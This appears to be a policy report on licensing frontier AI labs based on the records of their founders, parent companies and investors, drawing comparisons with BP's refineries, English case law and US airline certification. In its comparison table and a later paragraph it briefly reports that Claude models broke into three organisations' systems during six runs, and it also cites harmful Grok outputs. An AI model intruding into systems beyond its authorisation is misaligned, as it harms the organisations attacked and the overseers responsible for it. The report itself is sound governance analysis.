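
Mustafa Suleyman, who led Inflection, had co-founded DeepMind. His co-founders were Karén Simonyan, who had been a senior researcher at DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, an investor who had co-founded LinkedIn. Suleyman's record was mixed. He had helped set up DeepMind's ethics research group in 2017, but he had also helped lead its health business, which received the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust. Britain's Information Commissioner ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law by handing them over. Although the ruling was against the trust, a licensing body could have asked Suleyman what checks he had made before DeepMind accepted the data.

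From its founders' records, one might have expected Inflection to be a lab whose leader took public policy seriously but whose safety practice needed a closer look. In July 2023 Inflection joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release with the help of outside experts and to protect the weights from theft.

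In March 2024 Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff moved to Microsoft. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. That May, under new management, it signed another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, which required each signatory to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later included Inflection among the signatories that had not done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) named twelve companies with published policies, and Inflection was not one of them. It may have seen no need for a policy if it had stopped building frontier models.

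Inflection therefore never showed whether its founders could run a safe frontier lab. If a regulator had licensed it in the summer of 2023 because of Suleyman's experience, the main reason for the licence would have disappeared within a year. The promises would have stayed with a company that had lost most of the people meant to carry them out.

### Prediction and outcome compared

The table compares the three labs on the same measures. Its ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, which graded nine AI companies.

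| Measure | Anthropic | xAI | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Source labs | OpenAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | DeepMind |
| Founders' safety duties | Vice president of safety and policy at OpenAI | None known | Helped set up DeepMind's ethics group |
| Prediction from source labs | Good | Good | Good |
| Prediction from founders' own safety work | Good | Doubtful | Mixed |
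| First finished safety framework | September 2023 | August 2025 | None known by December 2025 |
| Most serious known failures | Models broke into three organisations' systems | Antisemitic posts, then sexualised images of real people | None comparable known |
| Overall grade, summer 2026 | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), first of nine | F (0.65), seventh of nine | Not rated |
| Leading founders | Dario Amodei still chief executive in mid-2026 | At least six of twelve gone by February 2026 | Suleyman and Simonyan gone in March 2024 |

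Anthropic published its framework within about six months of releasing its first chatbot, although it had no similar policy to copy. xAI could draw on several published frameworks and still took about 21 months from the release of Grok. xAI was faster only when counting from each company's public announcement, finishing its framework in 25 months, while Anthropic took 28 to publish.

A panel of seven researchers and governance experts assigned the grades, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute sorted 37 indicators into six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each reviewer graded the domains within their expertise against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and averaged the six results.

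Anthropic ranked first, but its overall grade of C+ is hardly an endorsement. It got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling far more powerful systems. The overall grade predates the July 2026 disclosure, and nobody knows how the panel would have weighed three intrusions against a prompt and detailed admission.

The scores allow a rough test of how well a source lab predicts a new lab's score. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while the average of all nine companies was about 1.27. If a new lab inherits one-fifth of its source lab's lead over the average, the same share used earlier for a founder's personal contribution, Anthropic's predicted score is 1.47. xAI's, using the mean of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is 1.45. Anthropic scored 1.2 points more than predicted and xAI 0.8 points less.

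Choosing a different share would not help. Even if new labs inherited the whole lead, the two predictions would be less than 0.14 points apart, while the real scores were 2.01 points apart. The test is crude because it uses 2026 ratings for companies that the founders left years earlier. Still, source labs with similar ratings produced both the best lab in the index and one of the worst, so a licensing body could not have used the source labs' names to tell the two apart.

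A forecast based on the founders' own safety work would have ranked Anthropic ahead of xAI. That fits the case for giving weight to what specific people have done, but such patterns are easy to find once the results are known, and the difference between the two labs could have other explanations.

### Rival explanations

Different motives might account for it. Anthropic's founders said they wanted to build AI safely, and their later conduct partly supports this. In February 2026, the month it dropped the pause promise, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the institute's panel criticised Anthropic's remaining military work, and in June Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in connection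 with a strike on a school in Iran.

Musk had professed similar motives for longer and to a much larger audience, so a licensing body that gave credit for public warnings would have given him more credit than the Amodeis. Either Musk sincerely feared AI and xAI's safety practices were still poor, or his fear was not sincere. The body could not have reliably told which in 2023, so a founder's stated motives deserve very little credit unless the founder has already given something up for them.

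Who controlled xAI explains more of its record than where its researchers had worked. They may have brought good habits from DeepMind and OpenAI, but Musk led the company, and the institute's reviewers found no defined authority for safety decisions and no body to advise on, audit or oversee those decisions. A careful researcher in that position could warn people, try to persuade them or resign.

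Anthropic began building such bodies early. When Anthropic had only about 40 staff, Daniela Amodei said it was turning its attention to culture and governance. It now has an officer responsible for carrying out the scaling policy and a separate trust that the board must consult before changing the policy. This would help explain why the panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and xAI an F. But this governance did not prevent the removal of the pause promise. It only made the change more orderly, since the policy's rules required the board to approve it after consulting the trust.

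Commercial pressure explains the change at Anthropic better than it explains the gap between Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises to pause, which suggests that the market pushed all four companies in the same direction regardless of who founded them.

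Anthropic and xAI faced similar competitors, so competitive pressure alone cannot explain why Anthropic published detailed tests while xAI left what a reviewer called "gaping holes". That pressure does limit what a founder's record can predict. Whatever judgement the Amodeis brought from OpenAI, they still worked in a market where pausing could mean falling behind. A licence that applied to every frontier developer would make competition less of an excuse, because rivals would have to meet the same conditions.

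Anthropic may also look better because it publishes more. The institute relies mainly on public information and admits that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Anthropic answered its survey in 2026, but xAI, for the first time, did not. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose marks on either without being any more dangerous.

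But disclosure doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Anthropic's published domain grades, converted to numbers, average about 2.10 points higher than xAI's. Without the information sharing domain, the lead is still 2.06. The current harms domain probably depends least on what a company chooses to publish, since it draws on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Anthropic received a B- in that domain and xAI an F.

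Disclosure matters much more when a licensing body counts incidents. The public knows about the six Claude runs because Anthropic searched for them and published what it found. xAI has published no comparable search, so the absence of similar intrusions from its record is very weak evidence that none occurred. Grok's failures, by contrast, happened in public on X, where xAI could not have hidden them.

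### What three cases cannot show

The index rates only two of the three labs, so it allows only one comparison between the predicted and actual order. A licensing body that tossed a coin would have put Anthropic ahead of xAI half the time. It would take five separate pairs of labs, all ordered correctly, to reduce the probability of succeeding by chance to about 3 percent. Anthropic and xAI also differ in too many ways, including their owners, founders and products, to work out how much each difference contributed.

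All three labs raised a lot of money and became famous. Many others with founders from the same source labs have failed, stayed small or published almost nothing, and nobody has followed them as closely. Looking only at the survivors would understate the safety capability that founders bring with them if careful labs often run out of money while reckless ones survive, and overstate it if labs with bad safety records tend to collapse.

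None of the three is known to have caused a catastrophe, which a licence would mainly exist to prevent. Written frameworks, test results and small incidents may be related to the risk of one, but these cases are not enough to establish how closely. They also don't show how the founders would have behaved under a licence, because Anthropic could drop its pause promise by a vote of its own board and xAI could miss its deadline without needing permission.

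A licensing body could collect better evidence by writing down a prediction for every applicant before it decides, and checking it some years later. That would prevent it from deciding afterwards which parts of a founder's past had mattered. But it would see results only for the labs it licensed, so if it refused every applicant whose founders had no safety experience, it would never find out how many of those labs would have been safe.

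## When a parent company's or investor's record counts

At xAI, Elon Musk's control appears to have mattered more than any habits his researchers learned at their earlier labs. A licensing body would therefore want to know who controls an applicant and whether any investor can influence what it does. AI laws already consider corporate connections, but mainly to determine how big a developer is.

### Affiliates in New York's law

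Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with the developer's own when deciding whether the developer is large enough for the heavier duties. The New York State Senate's text defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. "Person" includes companies, so the definition covers a lab's parent, its subsidiaries and any sister company with the same owner, but not an investor that has no control.

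Adding up the group's revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. It also reflects what the group can afford to spend on compliance. But neither reason concerns the parent's ability to manage danger. If a supermarket chain bought a small lab that had trained a frontier model, the chain's sales would make the lab a large developer, but the lab would gain nobody who could test a model or secure it against theft.

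A large developer must also file a statement about its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the same 5 percent rule applies as in the FRONTIER Act, including for former owners. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A missing or false statement can cost it $1,000 a day.

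The rule for public companies could miss the person with the most control over a developer. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta but owns far less than half of its shares. Because the Act doesn't define an "interest" in a developer, Meta's statement might not name him or anyone else.

Even a complete list would only give a licensing body a starting point. It would show who stands to profit from a release, but not who appoints the lab's head of security or whether an owner has the right to stop a training run.

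### Money, working systems and authority

A parent can fund a new lab, give it working safety systems, and exercise authority over its decisions. The parent's safety record can carry over to the lab only through the safety systems and the authority.

Safety work takes money, since testers, security engineers and chips that sit idle during a pause are all expensive, but a careful parent's money buys the same things as anyone else's. If the lab has already spent the money on a security team, the licensing body can assess the team directly, and extra credit for the parent would count the team twice. If the lab hasn't spent the money yet, it could just as easily use it for a larger training run.

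A parent's money is most useful for safety when it lets the lab delay a release. For example, a parent might promise in writing to cover the lab's costs through a six-month delay. A licensing body should check whether the parent can withdraw that promise. If the parent can, the lab may feel more pressure to release on time than it would with a smaller reserve of its own.

Working safety systems, such as a security department, deserve credit to the extent that they cover the lab's own work. If a monitoring team catches 90 percent of intrusions on the machines it watches, but watches only 40 percent of the lab's machines, it will catch 36 percent of all intrusions, assuming attackers choose their targets at random. Even a lab's own systems can fail to cover its most dangerous work, as OpenAI's monitoring software did before the Hugging Face breach.

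A parent with authority over a lab can hurry it as well as stop it, so a licensing body should ask whether the parent has that authority and how the parent has used it.

| What the parent supplies | Documents that would prove it | What to check in them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Bank statements, a signed funding commitment and the lab's safety budget | Whether the parent can withdraw the money if the lab delays a release |
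| Working safety systems | A service agreement, monitoring logs from the lab's own servers, and files on past incidents | Whether the systems cover unreleased models and internal tests |
| Authority | The lab's articles, the shareholder agreement, rules on who can stop a run, and board minutes | Whether anyone has used the power, and whether it was to slow the lab down or speed it up |

The documents in the last two rows are useful partly because they are hard to produce just for an application. A parent company can have genuine monitoring logs for the past year only if it was monitoring its servers during that time, whereas its lawyers can write a group safety policy in a week.

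### BP's five refineries

BP's American refineries are good evidence against assuming that a lab shares its parent's safety culture when the two have few formal links, even if the lab argues that it does. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent study of how it managed safety at all five of its US refineries.

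BP appointed an 11-member panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) studied process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks rather than slips and falls. Its members and staff visited the refineries, held public meetings nearby, interviewed refinery staff and corporate managers, read company documents, and surveyed the workforce. Technical consultants also reviewed process safety on site.

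The panel concluded that each refinery had "its own separate and distinct process safety culture". The table lists each refinery's owner before BP and the panel's findings on whether managers and workers there trusted each other and spoke openly.

| Refinery | Previous owner | Trust and openness in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point, Washington | ARCO | Very positive |
| Carson, California | ARCO | Generally positive |
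| Texas City, Texas | Amoco | Not established, but apparently improving |
| Whiting, Indiana | Amoco | Not established, but apparently improving |
| Toledo, Ohio | Standard Oil of Ohio | Not established |

If an inspector had visited one of these refineries and assumed that another was in the same group, positive or not, the assumption would have been wrong for six of the ten possible pairs. Yet the refineries had the same parent, made similar products and faced similar hazards. An AI lab and its parent will often have much less in common.

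The two refineries with good relations had both belonged to ARCO, which BP bought in 2000. If former ownership made no difference, the ARCO pair would have had a one in ten chance of being the best two. This is only suggestive, because such a pattern is easy to spot once the results are in. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked that the study cover refineries BP obtained through mergers and acquisitions, so it evidently thought their history might matter. If the pattern is real, about six years under BP did not give the refineries a common culture. Similarly, a lab that joined a careful company last year might have changed very little.

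BP's faults as a parent seem to have spread further than the strengths of its best refinery. All five refineries showed some lack of operating discipline, tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious risks, but Cherry Point's openness had not spread to Toledo. The panel criticised BP's leaders for giving plant managers wide discretion without making clear what BP expected of them on process safety, and found that headquarters had overloaded refinery staff with initiatives.

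A licensing body could therefore reasonably treat a parent's failures differently from its successes. If the parent's leaders have a history of weak oversight, every lab they control is exposed to it. Good practice elsewhere in the group helps an applicant only if someone brings it to the applicant's lab. Still, the Baker Panel's job was to find deficiencies, and it thought other companies had them too, so some of the shared faults may have come from the industry rather than from BP.

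BP's managers also misread the company's own record, taking its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The parent of an AI lab could make the same mistake by pointing to its record on workplace accidents or customer privacy. Such a record might show that the company follows rules, but it would be weak evidence that the company could contain an AI agent.

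### Parents in the English courts

Under English case law, a parent company's responsibility for safety at its subsidiary depends largely on what the parent did.

The claimant in *Chandler v Cape plc* (Court of Appeal, 2012) loaded bricks for a Cape subsidiary in 1959 and again in 1961 and 1962. Asbestos dust drifted over from an open-sided factory on the same site, and he later developed asbestosis. His former employer no longer existed, so he sued the parent company and won. Weir and Ganapathy describe this as the first case in which a court found a parent liable in negligence to a subsidiary's employee.

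The judges did not hold Cape responsible simply for owning the subsidiary. Lady Justice Arden set out four circumstances in which a parent might owe a duty to a subsidiary's workers:

1. The two companies are in the same business in a relevant respect.
2. The parent knows more, or ought to, about some relevant aspect of health and safety in the industry.
3. The parent knows, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe.
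4. The parent ought to foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on it to use its superior knowledge to protect them.

Cape met these conditions. UK Human Rights Blog's *Suing the corporate soul; parent company down for asbestosis* (2012) explains that the company was well aware of systemic failures at its subsidiary and knew more than the subsidiary about managing asbestos. By contrast, PIQR's *Thompson v Renwick Group plc* (2014) reports that the holding company took on no such duty. There was no evidence that it had any business apart from owning shares, and coordinating its subsidiaries' operations did not mean it had taken charge of their workers' safety.

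The UK Supreme Court took a broader approach in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019). According to Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019), 1,826 Zambians living near the Nchanga copper mine alleged that the mine had discharged toxic waste into their rivers since 2005. They sued the company that ran the mine and its parent, Vedanta. The court held unanimously that a parent can owe a duty of care to people in their position. White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK domiciled parent company may owe duty* reports that the court declined to sort parents into fixed categories because there was "no limit" to the ways a group might manage its companies.

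A parent company's liability depends on how far it used its chance to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the relevant operations. Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* gives the examples of a parent that issues faulty safety guidelines to the whole group, takes active steps to make its subsidiaries follow them, or publicly claims to supervise a subsidiary but fails to do so.

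In *Vedanta*, the court decided only whether the case could go ahead in England, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* points out. The company settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no judge ruled on what it had done at the mine. American law has a similar principle for pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable as an operator if it itself manages a facility's polluting operations.

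A licensing body could ask, as the courts do, how involved the parent was in the subsidiary's safety. Involvement shows that the parent's record is relevant, but the licensing body would still have to examine that record to decide whether it helps or hurts the application. Cape, for example, was involved enough in safety to be liable, and it had done the job badly.

The cases also suggest that a licensing body could test a parent's sincerity by asking it to state in writing which of the lab's safety decisions it will supervise. After *Vedanta*, a parent that signs and then does nothing may give future claimants their best evidence against it. If it refuses on its lawyers' advice, that would show it wants credit for supervision without the responsibility. Signing willingly would be modest evidence that the parent means to take part, though a company near bankruptcy might sign regardless of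 its intentions.

### SpaceX, Meta and High-Flyer

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI could now present itself as part of a company with long experience of dangerous engineering. SpaceX has flown astronauts for NASA since 2020 and employs people who know how to stop a countdown when a reading looks wrong. Some of that experience might help an AI lab. But SpaceX's expertise is in rockets, and xAI's own staff presumably know more about the hazards of AI than SpaceX does. SpaceX would therefore have trouble meeting even the first two of Arden's conditions.

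SpaceX has also had trouble with its own regulator. In September 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed fining it $633,009 for allegedly breaking the terms of its licences in two launches in 2023, including by using a new control room before the agency had approved it. SpaceX disputed the allegations. A body that licensed AI labs would want to know how a parent company treats licence conditions in any industry.

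The larger difficulty is that Musk runs both companies. A parent company can check a lab if its executives are willing to overrule the lab's chief executive, but at SpaceX Musk would be overruling himself. About four months after the purchase, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no body at xAI to oversee safety decisions. They also saw no sign that SpaceX had brought its own review methods to the lab. A licensing body should give xAI no credit for SpaceX's record until the body has documents showing that SpaceX engineers can delay a Grok release.

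Meta Superintelligence Labs is a different case because it is a division of Meta, so the applicant would be Meta, which has a long track record. Meta set up the division in mid-2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in charge. The licensing body would have to ask whether the procedures behind Meta's record govern the new division. Belonging to the same company doesn't guarantee that, as BP's refineries showed, and a division full of highly paid newcomers might be allowed to work by its own rules.

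Meta has procedures, and many lawyers and policy staff who review its products. In February 2025 it published a framework in which it promised to stop developing a model if it found a critical risk that it could not reduce, although the Future of Life Institute later listed Meta among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause. But in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had permitted its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had Meta's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

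The new division did not write those rules, so they are not evidence about Wang. But they suggest that a licensing body should look for cases where Meta's reviewers refused something, because a review department that approves everything would look just as busy in an application.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that uses computers to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund and started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's backing. High-Flyer is usually described as DeepSeek's parent, but it may be more accurate to call them sister companies under Liang's control. Under New York's definition they would be affiliates either way, so the fund's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's size.

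High-Flyer funded DeepSeek and had bought thousands of advanced chips before US export controls cut off the supply. This backing may have spared the lab some commercial pressure. Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but getting advanced chips was. A lab that doesn't have to please outside investors can more easily delay a release.

That is a reason to think DeepSeek could afford to be cautious, but not that it is. A hedge fund's risk managers know how to limit losses from a bad trade. They are unlikely to know whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a trading fund has no obvious reason to employ people who would. High-Flyer's record would count in DeepSeek's favor only if DeepSeek could show that the fund had lent it something specific, such as a security team that protects the lab's servers as well as the trading systems.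 Liang has authority over both companies, but his decisions at DeepSeek would be better evidence than anything the fund has done.

### Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence

An investor's safety systems usually don't extend to the companies it invests in. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, became one of the largest investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in July 2026. The announcement didn't include the amount, but Reuters put it at $5 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026).

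NVIDIA (2026) said in the announcement that it had entered the partnership after getting "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Few outsiders have had such access, so SSI might cite it to a licensing body as a kind of independent review. But the announcement doesn't identify the reviewers or explain what they examined. It describes SSI's goal as AI that is powerful and "robustly aligned", without mentioning any test for dangerous capabilities, security check or rule for stopping a training run. Sutskever said that the lab had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's reviewers were probably assessing that claim, which is about how well the method works.

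Nvidia's reviewers may have looked at safety too. A licensing body could ask Nvidia for their notes and interview them in confidence. Without that information, Nvidia's decision to invest is evidence of little more than that people with technical knowledge found SSI's research promising.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that the deal helps Nvidia fend off Google as a rival supplier. Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia has some reason to care about a disaster, because it would lose its stake if SSI collapsed. But the harm to the public from a dangerous model could far exceed $5 billion, and Nvidia sells more chips when labs train larger models.

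Nvidia's investment makes SSI's safety capability more important but doesn't add to it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. If SSI trains much more capable models with the same few people watching them, the investment will have made the lab more dangerous.

Nvidia almost certainly doesn't control SSI through its shares. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives the lab's valuation as $32 billion. If Nvidia bought $5 billion of new shares at that price, it would own about 14 percent, and less if the price was higher. Without control, Nvidia isn't an affiliate under New York's law, so its revenue doesn't count towards SSI's. SSI has no sales of its own, so it wouldn't have to tell the state who owns it.

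A small stake can still bring influence. When Globes reported the suspected pressure on Sutskever to launch, it listed Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and several others as backers, but did not say which of them applied it or how. Venture investors can often veto the sale of a company or the issuing of new shares, and they can decline to invest in the next round. Nvidia could in principle also slow its deliveries of computers. Any of these backers could use such leverage to insist on better safety testing, though none is publicly known to have done so at SSI.

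The most useful document here would be the contract for the money and computers. If it ties a payment or a delivery to a launch date, the licensing body would know that SSI could lose its funding by delaying a launch for safety reasons. If it lets an investor demand a security audit, the licensing body could give a little credit for that right, and more once the investor had used it.

### Famous backers and what they signal

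Thinking Machines also has well-known investors. According to Circlo, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led its $2 billion funding round in July 2025, with Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and ServiceNow taking part, at a valuation of $10 billion. Singh gives a valuation of $12 billion, which would agree with Circlo's figure if Circlo's excludes the $2 billion raised. At $12 billion, the round's investors would together own about 17 percent of the lab.

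The investors seem to have little formal power over the lab. The Information reported in 2025 that Mira Murati's vote on the board would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. If that is still so, even an investor with a board seat and a strong interest in safety could only try to persuade her. Cisco, one of the investors, sells network security products and employs many security experts, but a licensing body should credit the lab with that expertise only if Cisco's people work on the lab's network.

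Thinking Machines may depend on Nvidia more than the shareholdings suggest. Nvidia later announced an agreement that included a further "significant investment" and a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of its computers for the lab. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a data centre of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The lab raised about $2 billion that year, so someone else will presumably have to pay for most of it. Whoever pays will influence how soon the lab must start earning money, even if they own no shares.

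A new lab still has a reason to name its investors in an application, because research on an earlier generation of start-ups suggests that it works. In *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999), Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels studied venture-backed biotechnology companies. They argued that outsiders who can't judge a young company directly will judge it by the prominence of its partners and investors. Companies with prominent alliance partners and corporate investors went public sooner, and at higher valuations, than others.

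Stuart, Hoang and Hybels found that much of the benefit of having prominent investors came from the status a young company gained by association, rather than from the investors picking better companies or helping them improve. They did not study safety, and the outcomes they measured, stock market listing and share price, depend on what other investors believe in a way that laboratory accidents do not.

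Like those outsiders, a licensing body would be judging an unfamiliar company with well-known backers. As with founders from the same lab, it should not count each backer as separate evidence, since later investors may have joined partly because Andreessen Horowitz or Nvidia had already invested.

Investors' names reveal little about a lab's safety. For example, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia have invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines, but one lab has published test results and named its outside testers, while the other has published almost nothing. The shared investors either did not ask both labs for the same disclosures or could not get them.

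### Microsoft's safety board with OpenAI

An investor can obtain a real safety role by contract. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 without owning a majority of it, and the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. On paper, the board gave Microsoft a working system and some authority, so a similar arrangement could justify giving a new lab credit for its investor's record.

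It seems to have worked unevenly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. A Microsoft spokesman disputed his account. But the journalist Keach Hagey also reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Sam Altman, that Microsoft ran a test in India before the board had approved it.

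On OpenAI's side, Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that it had approved only one. Judging by Hagey's account, the joint board also seems to have been responsible for the review that Murati insisted on after Altman told her that a new model could skip it.

If these accounts are right, the board depended on individuals such as Toner and Murati who were willing to check. Microsoft was also a poor choice as the only outside member, because it wanted OpenAI's models for its own products and so had a reason to want them released quickly. An investor with no products to launch would have been a more independent reviewer, though it might have known less about the technology.

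A licensing body that receives a similar agreement from a new lab should ask for the board's minutes and compare the dates of its approvals with the dates when the lab or its investor first released each model to users. It should also find out who can call a meeting, whether the investor's members alone can block a release, and what happens if either company goes ahead anyway. If the lab has not yet released anything, the licensing body will have no dates to compare and could give credit only for the powers the contract creates.

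## How aviation, nuclear and financial regulators judge managers' past records

Airlines, nuclear reactors and banks need a licence before they open, so their regulators have long had to judge companies with no operating history. They examine the careers of the people in charge, but they treat a good career as one requirement among several, usually tie it to a particular job, and expect to be told when the person leaves.

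### Starting an airline

A new American airline needs two approvals. The Department of Transportation decides whether the company is fit to go into business, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency within the department, decides whether it can fly safely.

The US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers* describes a three-part test of fitness. The Department asks whether the key personnel have enough business and aviation experience for the kind of flying they propose, whether the company understands its costs and can pay them, and whether the company, its owners or its managers have a history of safety violations or consumer fraud. An applicant has to pass all three parts, so a founder's strong record cannot make up for a lack of money.

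Each key person must submit a full job history, inside and outside aviation, with dates and duties, and account for any period of unemployment. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Information Packet on How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012), key personnel include the directors, the senior executives, the main technical managers and any large shareholder who could influence the company. Anyone who will work part-time must state how much time they will give the airline and what other job they have. The Department normally puts the résumés on a public docket, and interested parties have 21 days to object. Former colleagues and competitors can therefore point out exaggerations that an official might miss.

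How far back the Department looks depends on the kind of evidence. The applicant must report charges of fraud, felony, antitrust violations or deceptive business practices from the past 10 years, including how each case ended. It must report accidents from the past year, and older ones if an investigation is still open. The guide gives no time limit for cases where a manager was an officer, director or shareholder of an aviation company when it was found to have knowingly broken aviation law. For pending cases against a manager's former company, only events during that person's time there count. By the same principle, Mira Murati would not be blamed for decisions OpenAI made in 2026.

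To pass the financial part of the test, an airline needs enough money to cover all its start-up costs and three months of normal operations, without counting any ticket sales. A third party, such as a bank, has to confirm that the money exists. An airline that expected to spend $30 million before its first flight and $200 million in its first year would need $80 million.

David Neeleman, the founder of Breeze Airways, had about as strong a record as the Department is likely to see, having already founded JetBlue, WestJet and Azul. ch-aviation's *DOT tentatively grants scheduled authority to Breeze Airways* reports that Breeze applied in February 2020 and still had to answer further questions late that year before the Department tentatively found that it met the financial, ownership and personnel requirements. AirlineGeeks' *Breeze Airways Receives Final Federal Authorization, Prepares for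 Operations* (2021) reports that the final certificate limited the airline to 22 large aircraft, though it could apply for more.

Neeleman's record presumably helped Breeze pass the experience part of the test, but the Department still limited the airline's growth. It puts some limit on most new carriers, such as a cap on the number of aircraft or an expiry date. It also requires a progress report, including an up-to-date list of senior managers, after the first year of flights, when the airline has a short record of its own.

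An applicant with a small record can use it to support a request to expand. SkyWest Charter, which has the same owner as SkyWest Airlines, already ran an air taxi service when it applied to fly more often with 30-seat jets. The US Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2025) found it fit, over objections from several unions and two members of Congress, because nobody had produced evidence that its existing or proposed flights were unsafe. SkyWest Charter had promised some extra precautions, such as putting two fully qualified captains in every cockpit, and some objectors wanted the Department to make them binding. The company replied that the Department had tentatively found it fit without relying on those promises. These objectors had a point, because a company can drop a voluntary precaution once it has its licence.

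### A chief executive's fraud

A bad record can have much more effect than a good one. Aerodynamics Incorporated (ADI), a charter airline that the Department had found fit in 2003, applied in June 2014 to run scheduled flights between Youngstown, Ohio, and Chicago. It disclosed that an investor was suing Scott Beale, its chief executive and majority owner. Three weeks later a jury found that Beale had committed fraud by obtaining $500,000 with a false claim that the airline had a guaranteed contract.

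ADI sent the US Department of Transportation more information four times over the next four months without mentioning the verdict. Officials found out from the press in November. The Department's *Order to Show Cause* (2015) proposed to reject the application and revoke the charter certificates ADI already held. The fraud had nothing to do with how ADI flew or maintained its aircraft, but the Department reasoned that Beale had shown disregard for the law, that he controlled the company, and that ADI's silence cast doubt on whether it would report other problems.

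Runyan's *Ex-CEO of airline seeking to offer local flights to sell 100% ownership* reported that Beale resigned four days after the order and agreed to sell his shares. The Department was "highly encouraged" but wanted to know about any agreements between Beale and the new managers, according to The Business Journal's *DOT encouraged but wants more info from ADI*. Officials evidently worried that Beale could keep his influence after giving up his title. According to Runyan's *Completion of airline sale could help launch daily air service*, when the sale closed that July, ADI reported that all its shares had changed hands and that a voting trust Beale had set up had ended.

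Airlines must also promptly report substantial changes in management to the Department, which then decides whether the company is still fit. Under *Title 14* of the federal regulations, these changes include appointing a new president, chief executive or chief operating officer, or replacing half the other key personnel within 12 months. If Thinking Machines had been an airline, its loss of four co-founders in under a year would probably have prompted a review.

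### Five required posts

The FAA starts from the jobs that an airline needs someone to do. eCFR's *Part 119*, the current text of the rules, requires a full-time director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector at an airline that flies under Part 121, the rules for most scheduled airlines. The rules then set minimum experience for four of the five posts. At an airline with large aircraft, they are:

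| Post | Minimum experience | How recent |
|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | 3 years managing flight operations and 3 years as a pilot in command | Management within the past 6 years, and flying too for a first appointment |
| Chief pilot | 3 years as a pilot in command | Within the past 6 years for a first appointment |
| Director of maintenance | 3 years of maintenance or repair, 1 year as a supervisor and 1 year responsible for returning aircraft to service | The 3 years within the past 6 |
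| Chief inspector | 3 years of maintenance on large aircraft, including 1 year as an inspector, and 1 year as a supervisor | No general limit |

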